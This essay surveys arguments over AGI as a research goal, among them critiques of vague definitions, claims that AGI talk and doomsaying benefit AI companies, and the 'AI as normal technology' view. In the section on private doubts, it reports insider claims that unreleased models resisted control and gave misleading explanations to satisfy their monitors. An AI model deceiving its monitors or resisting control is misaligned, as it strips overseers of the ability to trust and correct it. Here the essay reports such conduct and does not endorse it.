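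Altmeyer and colleagues gave a small, untrained neural network distorted coordinates mixed with irrelevant random numbers, then fitted the same kind of probe to its internal activity. The probe still produced a rough world map for places held back from the fitting. Because the network had learned nothing, a map recovered by a probe is weak evidence that a model understands geography. The researchers also found equally meaningful patterns in a standard statistical summary of US government bond yields, which nobody had linked to AGI.

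These results are a good reason to distrust probes as proof of understanding, but they show less about the influence of the idea of AGI. The untrained network received the coordinates in distorted form, while Llama 2 received only names and must have picked up the locations during training. People may also have been readier to see intelligence in Llama 2 because it can hold a conversation. Ordinary scientific criticism had some effect too, since Gurnee and Tegmark made more careful claims in a revised version.

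### Presuming value-neutrality

This trap is treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political, social or ethical judgements. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept because, like health, it both describes and evaluates. Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. The paper's example is universal intelligence, the idea behind Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula doesn't mention ethics, but it gives more weight to skill in simple environments, and no measurement could show that this weighting is correct.

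Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) had already developed this argument at length in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They wrote it because the larger group kept running into incompatible ideas of AGI while working on its critique. The three examined the best-known definitions and identified choices that depend on what people value.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which work counts? | Work with economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Also work that people value for other reasons (Morris and colleagues) |
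| Do physical tasks count? | No (Morris and colleagues) | Yes; one proposed test is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Whose intelligence is the standard? | One person's (most benchmarks) | A group's, or that of all humanity (Bostrom) |
| Does intelligence include judging goals? | No, only achieving them (Legg and Hutter) | Yes, so a system might question the goals people give it |

The last choice shows how much can depend on a definition. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart see some appeal in machines that can dissent from their instructions. A safety researcher working on corrigibility might consider the same machines a serious danger, and more data about existing models would not settle that disagreement.

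*Unsocial Intelligence* also questions whether Levels of AGI is as neutral as it appears. Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risks. Somebody also has to decide which risks matter most, and calling the scale "useful" doesn't specify whom it is useful for.

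The three authors want the people AI will affect to help define its goals. They argue that publishing the reasons for a technical choice isn't enough, because most people lack the expertise to turn those reasons into an alternative. They point to elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, rather than a referendum on every issue, as ways to combine expertise with public participation. A simpler first step would be for research programmes and funding agencies to state explicitly why general intelligence is valuable, as *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) recommends.

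Defining AGI involves value judgements about which human abilities matter most. This part of the case needs the least new evidence, because it follows from the meaning of "intelligence". Narrower goals involve value judgements too, since a hospital that sets out to shorten patients' stays has decided that speed matters. But a definition of AGI ranks a much larger set of human abilities at once, so more people have a stake in it.

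### Goal lottery

A goal lottery occurs when money, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt a goal with too little scientific, engineering or social merit. The name echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which the available equipment favours some ideas over others. For instance, deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) revived in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing had become widely available.

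Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter because it reduces many different considerations to economic value. They also criticize the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks. High scores bring prestige and funding, but a model may have seen the questions during training, and the test may not resemble anything its users need. They were wary even of Chollet's ARC benchmarks, which aim to broaden research, because they expected media attention to turn the benchmarks into another contest. Events in 2026 partly support this prediction. Teams raised their ARC-AGI-3 scores enormously by changing the software around existing models, although methods for working out the rules of an unfamiliar game may have wider uses.

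A third example is the neglect of deep learning for several decades while industry invested in expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' rules. It shows that fashion can mislead a whole field, but it is a poor argument against AGI because expert systems performed narrow tasks.

### Generality debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. The paper lists eight meanings of generality, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with unfamiliar data, and handling several kinds of input. Most papers that rely on the concept of generality don't specify which meaning applies.

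Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres give an example from engineering. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system advertised for any environment has no standard conditions. In Hendrix's interview, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a similar complaint about training data. She says that what developers call general data is a mix of newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction, pictures of cats and much else. Because they call it general, they don't examine what it contains and can't reasonably predict how the model will behave. Salvaggio describes a social version of the debt, in which people use more energy now and hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis later.

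This trap is clearly connected to AGI, since generality is part of the name, but a company that sells one chatbot to schools, banks and clinics has the same testing problem even if it never mentions AGI. Leaving a tool's uses open is not always a mistake. Computer makers do so, and their customers find uses that nobody planned. It becomes a problem when a clinic starts using the chatbot to decide which patients to see first and nobody has tested it for that.

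### Normalized exclusion

The final trap is leaving out people and disciplines that could help set better goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that those left out include communities affected by AI, experts in other fields, and institutions that can't afford enough computing power.

The paper's best-known example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. The press reported the problem in 2015, and according to the paper it still occurred more than eight years later. But that software was built for a narrow task, so the pursuit of AGI doesn't explain why its makers overlooked the people it failed. The reported profit threshold for AGI in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft supports the paper's argument better, because two companies privately set a test for a technology meant to benefit everyone.

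Mitchell argues that developers who believe a system is general see no need to learn from fields such as medicine and mathematics, because they assume the system can already do that work. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have contributed little to discussions of AGI, although nearly everyone involved expects it to transform work. Salvaggio also suspects that people who doubt AGI rarely train for a career in building it, so those who enter the field tend to believe in it.

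Unequal access to computing power is the hardest problem to attribute to the goal of AGI. The computing power needed to train leading models has doubled every few months, and even top universities have only a fraction of what large companies use. Companies that pursue AGI through scaling widen this gap, but they would have a reason to build large models anyway if larger models attracted more customers.

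### Three recommendations

The authors recommend highly specific goals, a plurality of goals and approaches, and wider inclusion in choosing them. Each recommendation targets several traps.

| Trap | Specific goals | Many goals | Wider inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supercharging bad science | Yes | | |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Yes | | Yes |
| Goal lottery | Yes | Yes | |
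| Generality debt | Yes | | |
| Normalized exclusion | | Yes | Yes |

The case against AGI as a research goal rests mostly on the advantages of specific goals. Specific goals let outsiders check what developers have achieved, and developers can't exploit them for their own purposes as easily as vague ones. Mitchell once worked at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help particular people. A team building a reading aid for blind users, for example, can ask those users what they need and then measure whether they read faster or with fewer mistakes.

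Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest encouraging many research goals by dividing computing power more evenly, instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They accept that one shared goal may sometimes be necessary, as in a response to climate change. They oppose making AGI the goal of the whole field, but their recommendation leaves room for some researchers to pursue it. Dividing computing power more evenly would be difficult in practice because companies own much of it, and the researchers who read conference papers can't redistribute it.

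Wider inclusion would bring in users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results, and the workers who label training data. The paper cites studies in which diverse groups solved problems better and less hierarchical teams produced more innovative science. Those findings make the recommendation plausible, but they concern how well groups solve problems, which is a different task from choosing a field's goals. Including more people may also make it harder to agree on anything specific.

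### Would a better definition be enough?

The authors consider one opposing view in detail, that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They credit Levels of AGI with reducing the illusion of consensus and making some value judgements explicit, and admit they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps. They give three reasons for preferring their own position.

Critics of AGI as a research goal point out that people often like it because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This argument will persuade only readers who already prefer many specific goals. A researcher can also use a precise definition of AGI without wanting everyone else to pursue it.

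Their second reason is hype. However carefully researchers define AGI, the words "general" and "intelligence" seem to suggest something that can meet every need. People can attach hopes or fears to these words and then ask for money or power. Defenders of AGI will find this harder to answer, because researchers don't control how the public understands a word. In Hendrix's March 2025 interview, Mitchell predicted that organisations would soon declare AGI achieved, if only because of the money already spent on it. Brockman's remarks eighteen months later match the predicted declarations, but don't show that money was the motive.

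A later paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its tests on a psychological theory that divides human ability into broad areas. The models tested did well where knowledge mattered but were very weak at storing long-term memories. These results suggest that a better definition can be specific enough for a model to fail it, which deals with much of the problem of underspecification.

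The definition did not produce agreement. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject it as unnecessarily narrow and object to calling human abilities general at all. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family gave no answer without evidence of how much labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are one person's reading of systems that are now old. Still, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that research definitions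 narrow the possible meanings of AGI but leave some ambiguity. Better definitions therefore seem to do more to reduce bad science than to create consensus.

### Does AGI make the problems worse?

In the same interview, Blili-Hamelin says that every problem in the section on bad science "exists independently of AGI" and that the vagueness of the term makes the problem much worse. Researchers could test the second claim by taking two sets of similar studies, one presented as progress towards AGI and one not, and asking independent reviewers how often the conclusions go beyond the experiments. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* explains, often persuasively, how the AGI framing could make the traps worse, but it doesn't make this comparison or otherwise measure whether the framing has done so.

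The missing comparison matters because investment, commercial competition and public excitement all grew alongside talk of AGI, and any of them could lead researchers to rush or exaggerate. Altmeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed an AI system was helping them, even if the experimenters had described the system negatively. If people expect so much of AI in general, much of the hype might survive without the term AGI.

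Some researchers also distinguish the study of AGI from the publicity around it. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) calls AGI a well-established and rigorous field, and says speculation and hype have distorted how the public sees it. Blili-Hamelin's surprise at the quality of some of this work also supports the distinction. If they are right, the use of AGI as a slogan may do harm that research in the field does not.

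*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also cites the paper as evidence that AGI has become a north-star goal for AI research, but the paper's sixteen authors took that premise from earlier writers and did not survey the field. Salvaggio does cite a survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% of respondents put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

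### Is "benefiting human beings" more specific?

The third reason for rejecting a better definition is that technology should serve people, and pursuing AGI makes this easy to forget. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would therefore make benefiting people the unifying goal, if the field needs one. In their conference slides, they call this "the real goal".

Benefiting people is a weak goal by the standard of the authors' own first recommendation, because it doesn't say which people should benefit, how much, or at whose expense. A translation program may help travellers and put translators out of work. *Unsocial Intelligence* asks whom a standard is useful for, and the same question applies here. The goal also wouldn't distinguish the authors from the companies they criticise, since OpenAI already says it wants AGI to benefit all of humanity.

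There are two defences of making people's needs the unifying goal of research. One is that researchers already have good methods for finding out whether a technology meets those needs. A medical trial can show whether a diagnostic tool helps patients, whereas nobody has an agreed trial for AGI. But the trial is informative because somebody has chosen a specific goal by naming the patients and the outcome, and the unifying goal adds little to that.

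The other defence concerns procedure. People disagree about what counts as a benefit, and under the proposal they would settle such disagreements through open deliberation, with decision-makers accountable to those affected. This makes the proposal more substantial because it provides a way to choose goals, even though it doesn't choose them. It also weakens the case against AGI, since people who deliberated fairly might decide they wanted it built.

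Salvaggio responds to the fear that research would become less ambitious without AGI by pointing out that society already has many hard problems that computing could help people understand. This is a fair answer about motivation, but it doesn't address the need for systems that can handle unforeseen uses.

### Replacing the north star

Other critics agree that AGI is a poor goal but want to replace it with another. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps where people have no skill. They argue that evolution made humans specialists. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, because ordinary programs play far better.

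They say a goal must be feasible, consistent and measurable. They think OpenAI's definition isn't measurable, because testers would need an endlessly growing list of tasks. They would instead measure how quickly a system learns a new task. They reject the objection that this dispute is merely semantic, arguing that a mistaken idea of the final goal can make it harder to see how to reach it and can limit the field to imitating people.

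Learning speed is easier to measure than general intelligence, but the proposal repeats two of the problems that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. The definition leaves open who decides which tasks are "important". Goldfeder and colleagues say that their goal points towards two technical approaches, self-supervised learning and world models. If the whole field adopted it, researchers with other ideas could again find it harder to justify their work.

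*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) favours groups of specialised systems working together over ever larger general models, but keeps AGI as a "useful reference point" for the breadth of ability those groups should eventually reach. Developers would meanwhile work towards nearer goals.

Aguilera Briones proposes that public bodies audit any definition of AGI before they rely on it, and offers no new goal or definition. They would ask who wrote the definition, who gains if a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may change the threshold later. A company's definition can be correct even if the company profits from it, but a government might reasonably want someone else to apply it.

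## The case that talk of AGI serves the companies building it

Aguilera Briones thinks public bodies should ask who gains when a system meets a definition of AGI. Other critics argue that talk of AGI in general brings the companies building it investment, political support and freedom from scrutiny. They also think the vagueness of the term, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat as a scientific fault, is useful to the people selling AI.

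### How one goal outranks the rest

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, made this case in a 2025 chapter on AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because the goal is both abstract and absolute. A city can compare the likely benefits of a bus route with those of a clinic, but such comparisons don't work for AGI. A machine that could solve any problem seems worth more than the solution to one of them, and nobody has described the machine precisely enough for a sceptic to show that this estimate of its value is too high. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, add that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it, as with the $100 billion profit threshold.

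A goal of unlimited value can justify almost any sacrifice in the present. AI Now's main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concern about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that people aren't set up to solve climate change together, so the best chance is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. AI Now replies that this presents climate change as a technical problem and hides the need for political will, international cooperation and help for people who have lost their homes. Promoters of earlier technical fixes at least had to show how their technology would solve the problem.

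A society can sensibly make sacrifices now for a larger benefit later, but Schmidt's argument works only if AGI arrives in time, finds something that climate researchers haven't, and gets governments to act on it. The last condition conflicts with Schmidt's premise. If countries can't coordinate on the remedies they already have, a better plan from AGI would meet the same obstacle, unless it were a technology so cheap that countries would adopt it without an agreement.

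The people who bear the burden of AI development may also not be the ones who expect to benefit from it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), the digital humanities scholar O'Sullivan points to air pollution from Elon Musk's AI company in Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis. O'Sullivan also says that private investors keep the profits if AGI arrives, while the public is left with much of the bill for data centres and industrial policy if it doesn't.

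### Making one path look inevitable

People are less likely to object to a technology if they think it will come whatever they do. O'Sullivan calls creating this belief "the manufacture of inevitability". Since the middle of the twentieth century, forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is close enough to justify immediate investment but distant enough to postpone judgment of the forecast. Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction fits this pattern. Recent forecasts fit it less well, because the expected date has moved much closer and some people now say it has passed.

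O'Sullivan argues more convincingly that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Investors fund the companies that seem closest to AGI, researchers move to where the money is, and people with other ideas about AI can't get the staff or computers to try them. When large language models then improve faster than the alternatives, their success looks like proof that no other approach could have worked.

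AI Now argues that treating AGI as inevitable gives officials an excuse not to deal with the AI systems already in use. Hanna and Bender say promises of AGI helped motivate the Stargate investment in AI infrastructure and a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. At the Stargate announcement, the investor Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon", which makes the connection easy to see. It is harder to show that promises of AGI motivated the moratorium, because legislators may simply want to spare businesses from following fifty sets of rules.

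A historical example from AI Now complicates the argument. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought general advances in AI, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate the field. AI Now presents the initiative's failure as a warning about scaling up computing power. The episode also shows that governments can want general advances in AI even without the term AGI or today's companies promoting the goal.

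### Who counts as an expert

Talk of AGI can also move authority from people who know a problem to people who build models. AI Now mentions nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. Such groups have long had to argue for a place in these decisions. If a general system will soon understand nursing better than nurses do, their experience seems to matter less, and engineers seem to be the relevant experts. AI Now adds that predictions about the future of work often treat workers as passive recipients of a transformation, although they know a good deal about how it could go.

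In one of its examples, researchers reported in *Nature* that an automated laboratory guided by AI had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon objected that the researchers had failed to recognise systematic errors. The laboratory was a specialised system, and people overrated it without relying on the idea of AGI, so the case supports the value of specialist knowledge more than a complaint about AGI.

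The argument is strongest when it doesn't assume that anyone is lying. A founder who sincerely expects AGI in three years will ask for more money than one who expects a useful product, and investors hoping for an enormous return have reason to prefer the first founder. Believers will then end up running the largest companies, and their beliefs will shape what everyone else hears about AI. O'Sullivan goes further, saying that the shift of attention away from present problems is "neither accidental nor benign". This claim about motives is much harder to prove, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

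### The ideas behind the pursuit

Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres put more weight on belief. In a 2024 paper, they ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on funding links between organisations, and histories of eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children.

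Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans through technology, effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres say all seven descend from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, and share many members, a preoccupation with IQ, and an expectation of either utopia or apocalypse. Sympathetic billionaires have given the movements tens of billions of dollars. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the charge that systems built in pursuit of AGI harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of safety helps their makers evade accountability.

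In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. Gebru and Torres themselves accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views. The history Gebru and Torres trace helps explain why rich people paid for AGI research when there was nothing to sell. It is weaker as an objection to AGI, because a goal with ugly origins can still be worth pursuing, or can be dangerous for unrelated reasons.

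If the leaders of AI companies have believed for years that AGI could bring paradise or ruin, they probably mean their warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that companies talk about AGI because it makes them money, unless a sincere warning can also be good for business.

### Warnings as advertising

AI Now thinks warnings about AGI can help the companies building it. It writes that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The simplest reason is that warning people about a product's power also tells them that it is powerful. Someone who hears that a program might overthrow humanity may conclude that it can handle ordinary business tasks such as accounting.

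Warnings could help the companies in two other ways. O'Sullivan argues that executives who describe the danger present themselves as "reluctant guardians", the only people who understand the technology well enough to control it. Also, if AI is as dangerous as a weapon, governments will want their own country to have it first. AI Now connects this fear to American restrictions on exports to China and to the idea of an arms race, an idea that gives governments a reason to support their own companies.

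Writers with very different politics made versions of this claim in the autumn of 2026. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made it in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, and the Fox News columnist David Marcus made it from the right in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* (2026). Serazio (2026) made it in *Fortune*, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power.

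Jacobin observes that the warnings haven't hurt business. They may be good advertising, or customers may be ignoring them and buying AI because it is useful. Researchers could test this by comparing how investors treat companies that warn of catastrophe and similar companies that don't. The timing of warnings is even weaker evidence that they serve as marketing. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Quartz accepted that the argument might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic had updated its chatbot the same day. But Anthropic updates its products so often that such coincidences are hard to avoid.

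Warnings can also be bad for business, since they give legislators a reason to intervene. O'Sullivan says the role of guardian requires minimal regulation, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. A critic could answer that a leading company can afford rules that would ruin a smaller one. That might explain why Amodei asks for audits, but it is a less convincing explanation of the speed limit, which would restrict the leaders most.

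### People with nothing to sell

Many people who warn of catastrophe have no stake in an AI company, or have given up a job at one. Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said that humanity might not survive the next five years. Jones called this criti-hype and complained that Coxon offered no evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also rejects the prediction, but values Coxon's account as testimony about what people inside the two companies think. Marcus's distinction is sensible, because an employee can know what colleagues believe without being able to forecast extinction.

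Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of big business, held a panel on the existential threat of AI. Bender and Hanna (2026), in the notes to the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, describe this as part of a "descent into doomerism". They may think Sanders is mistaken, but they can't plausibly say he is trying to raise Anthropic's value. The same is true of outsiders who want the companies to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for a group of forecasters who want AI research and development paused as soon as possible.

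These examples refute the claim that warnings are only marketing. AI Now makes a different claim, about the effect of warnings rather than the motives behind them. Investors could conclude that AI is powerful from Sanders's warnings as well as from Amodei's. O'Sullivan also argues that a well-funded movement spread the idea of superintelligence through universities and government, so some people outside the companies may owe their careers to donors who share the companies' outlook. That is a reason to ask who funds the people giving warnings, but it applies much less to Sanders and Coxon than to a researcher at a donor's institute.

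### Private doubts and a delayed model

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry about their companies' models in private, which suggests that the warnings are not only for show. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The sources said that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some had produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

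This is good evidence that the fear is real, but not that it is bad for business, because the same article tells readers that both companies have models far more powerful than anything on sale. The article also gives the critics some support. Employees told Mills that they expect executives to choose profit over safety, which is close to what O'Sullivan says about the companies.

An action that sets a company back is better evidence of what it believes than a statement. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast data, by at least six weeks. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that six weeks is a lot in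 a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that cared only about winning the race would have little reason to delay.

Whether the delay was enough depends on how large the danger is. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and believes that careful developers can make the risk very small. The delay is consistent with what Amodei says he believes, but not with what the most worried employees believe.

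Amodei's essay also describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract recruits and rivals copy those practices to compete. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that customers sometimes respond in the same way. By this account, a reputation for safety is a commercial asset. Amodei regards that as the point of the strategy, because it gives competitors a selfish reason to behave well. A company that only wanted to look cautious would not need to delay a model, which counts against O'Sullivan's description of Anthropic's caution as "safety theatre". The more serious difficulty, which Amodei admits, is that the strategy works best for the leading company, and being ahead speeds up the whole field.

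### The cost of dismissing AGI

Some critics conclude from the companies' motives that the technology is a sham. In *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, February 2026), Dan Kagan-Kans argues that this view has kept much of the political left out of an important debate. Kagan-Kans mainly disputes the claim that language models are just autocomplete and Bender and Hanna's description of AI as "a con", and compares the autocomplete claim to saying that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. Both arguments make a mechanism sound trivial without examining what it does.

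People who think AI is fake see no need to plan for it, so those who take it seriously will write the rules. Kagan-Kans suggests that the left could instead work out how AI might improve public services, or what kind of basic income to offer if jobs disappear. Kagan-Kans also grants that the industry earned some distrust by promoting cryptocurrencies. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy, a progressive, accepts the warning and thinks her side can still shape the politics of AI if it settles on a clear story.

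The warning is about strategy, and a belief can be politically damaging and still be correct. Kagan-Kans is more convincing about the evidence. The article quotes the magazine *n+1* predicting in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. AI Now's chapter is also out of date. It says the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models" and cites a survey in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years. The word "shallow" no longer describes such a system, whether or not it should be called AGI.

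Kagan-Kans also finds it odd to claim both that employers are replacing workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. But an employer can save money with a tool that does the job badly, just as a firm can close its telephone helpline and leave customers with a website.

### When the sales pitch is true

A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from people's fear of fire, but fires do kill people. The company's interest is a good reason to check its figures against the fire brigade's, though it doesn't establish whether those figures are right. Likewise, the argument that talk of AGI brings AI companies money and power is a reason to want outside tests of what they say about their models, but it can't replace those tests.

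The part of the argument about power doesn't depend on AGI being a myth. O'Sullivan says that the distribution of technological power is a political choice whether or not superintelligence arrives, and that people can decide whether the police should use a neural network to predict crime without understanding how engineers train one. AI Now notes that a few companies already control the data and computing power that scaling requires, and would hold more power if they achieved AGI. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has more reason than a sceptic to ask who owns the computers and who could stop a release.

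## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

AI's effects depend on what hospitals, employers and governments do with it, as well as on who owns the computers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their view of AI on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In their sense of the word, a normal technology can still transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, which they see in both hopeful and fearful accounts of superintelligence.

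"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI as a tool that people can control, and predicts that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. It argues that people should keep treating AI as a tool, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

The normal technology view combines a prediction with a prescription, which makes it harder to test. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside account that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, reduces the view to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge of AI. If companies gave up that control and disaster followed, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people had ignored their advice, while critics could say that the forecast had failed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor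 (2025) defend combining the two, arguing that human decisions could still lead to very different futures.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

The forecast of slow change depends on separating several things that people call "AI progress". The essay distinguishes methods, applications and adoption, because a new method still has to be turned into a product, and a firm may buy a product without changing how it works. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own measure and obstacles.

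| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of whether people work better with the tool | Unreliable performance in real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, safety concerns |
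| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and customs |

Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, covers the last two rows. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories, which required owners to reorganise their businesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe computing as a ladder of generality, where each higher rung reduces the effort programmers need to make a computer do something new. Large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation program, and AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours of games against itself. But Narayanan and Kapoor say the trend has not held where mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand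 each round of driving. That is a reason to doubt that the ladder leads to AGI, imagined as a top rung where nobody has to build applications at all.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change, reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They attribute the delay to how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and think this could improve. That is a fair point about learning, but faster learning wouldn't remove the need for testing. A regulator would probably still want evidence from many miles of driving before trusting a new driving system.

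Real use also exposes the gap between capability (being able to do a task) and reliability (doing it nearly every time). If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. In Asterisk's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

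One of the essay's examples is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures help explain why organisations are slow to trust complex models with serious decisions. They had listed about fifty uses of programs that predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The sepsis case is a good argument for testing tools where people will use them, but it is weaker evidence that caution slows adoption, since the tool reached physicians anyway.

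The AI Futures Project considers the sepsis tool an out-of-date example because a hospital had to approve and install it, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably measured different habits. Adoption also looks faster or slower depending on the measure, since 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

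### Why AGI would not be a milestone

If AI changes society mainly through its use, a laboratory test can't identify the moment when society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor develop this argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it immediately affected war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

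They find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI. Definitions based on internal understanding are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe it. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to raise scores without making anything useful. They consider the definition in OpenAI's charter more relevant because it is based on economic effects, but those effects depend on society as well as the system. For example, AI can't fully replace medical researchers if people refuse to let it run large experiments on patients.

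Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (the ability to solve set tasks) from power (the ability to change the world). A model may write flawless payment software, but it can't move anyone's money until somebody gives it access to an account. Since people decide what access to give, they argue that no level of capability makes it inevitable that humanity will lose control.

The confusion in September 2026 over whether OpenAI had declared AGI fits the argument that nobody will know when AGI has arrived. But Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in May 2025 when they wrote that declaring AGI would have no implications for businesses. At the time, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on such a declaration.

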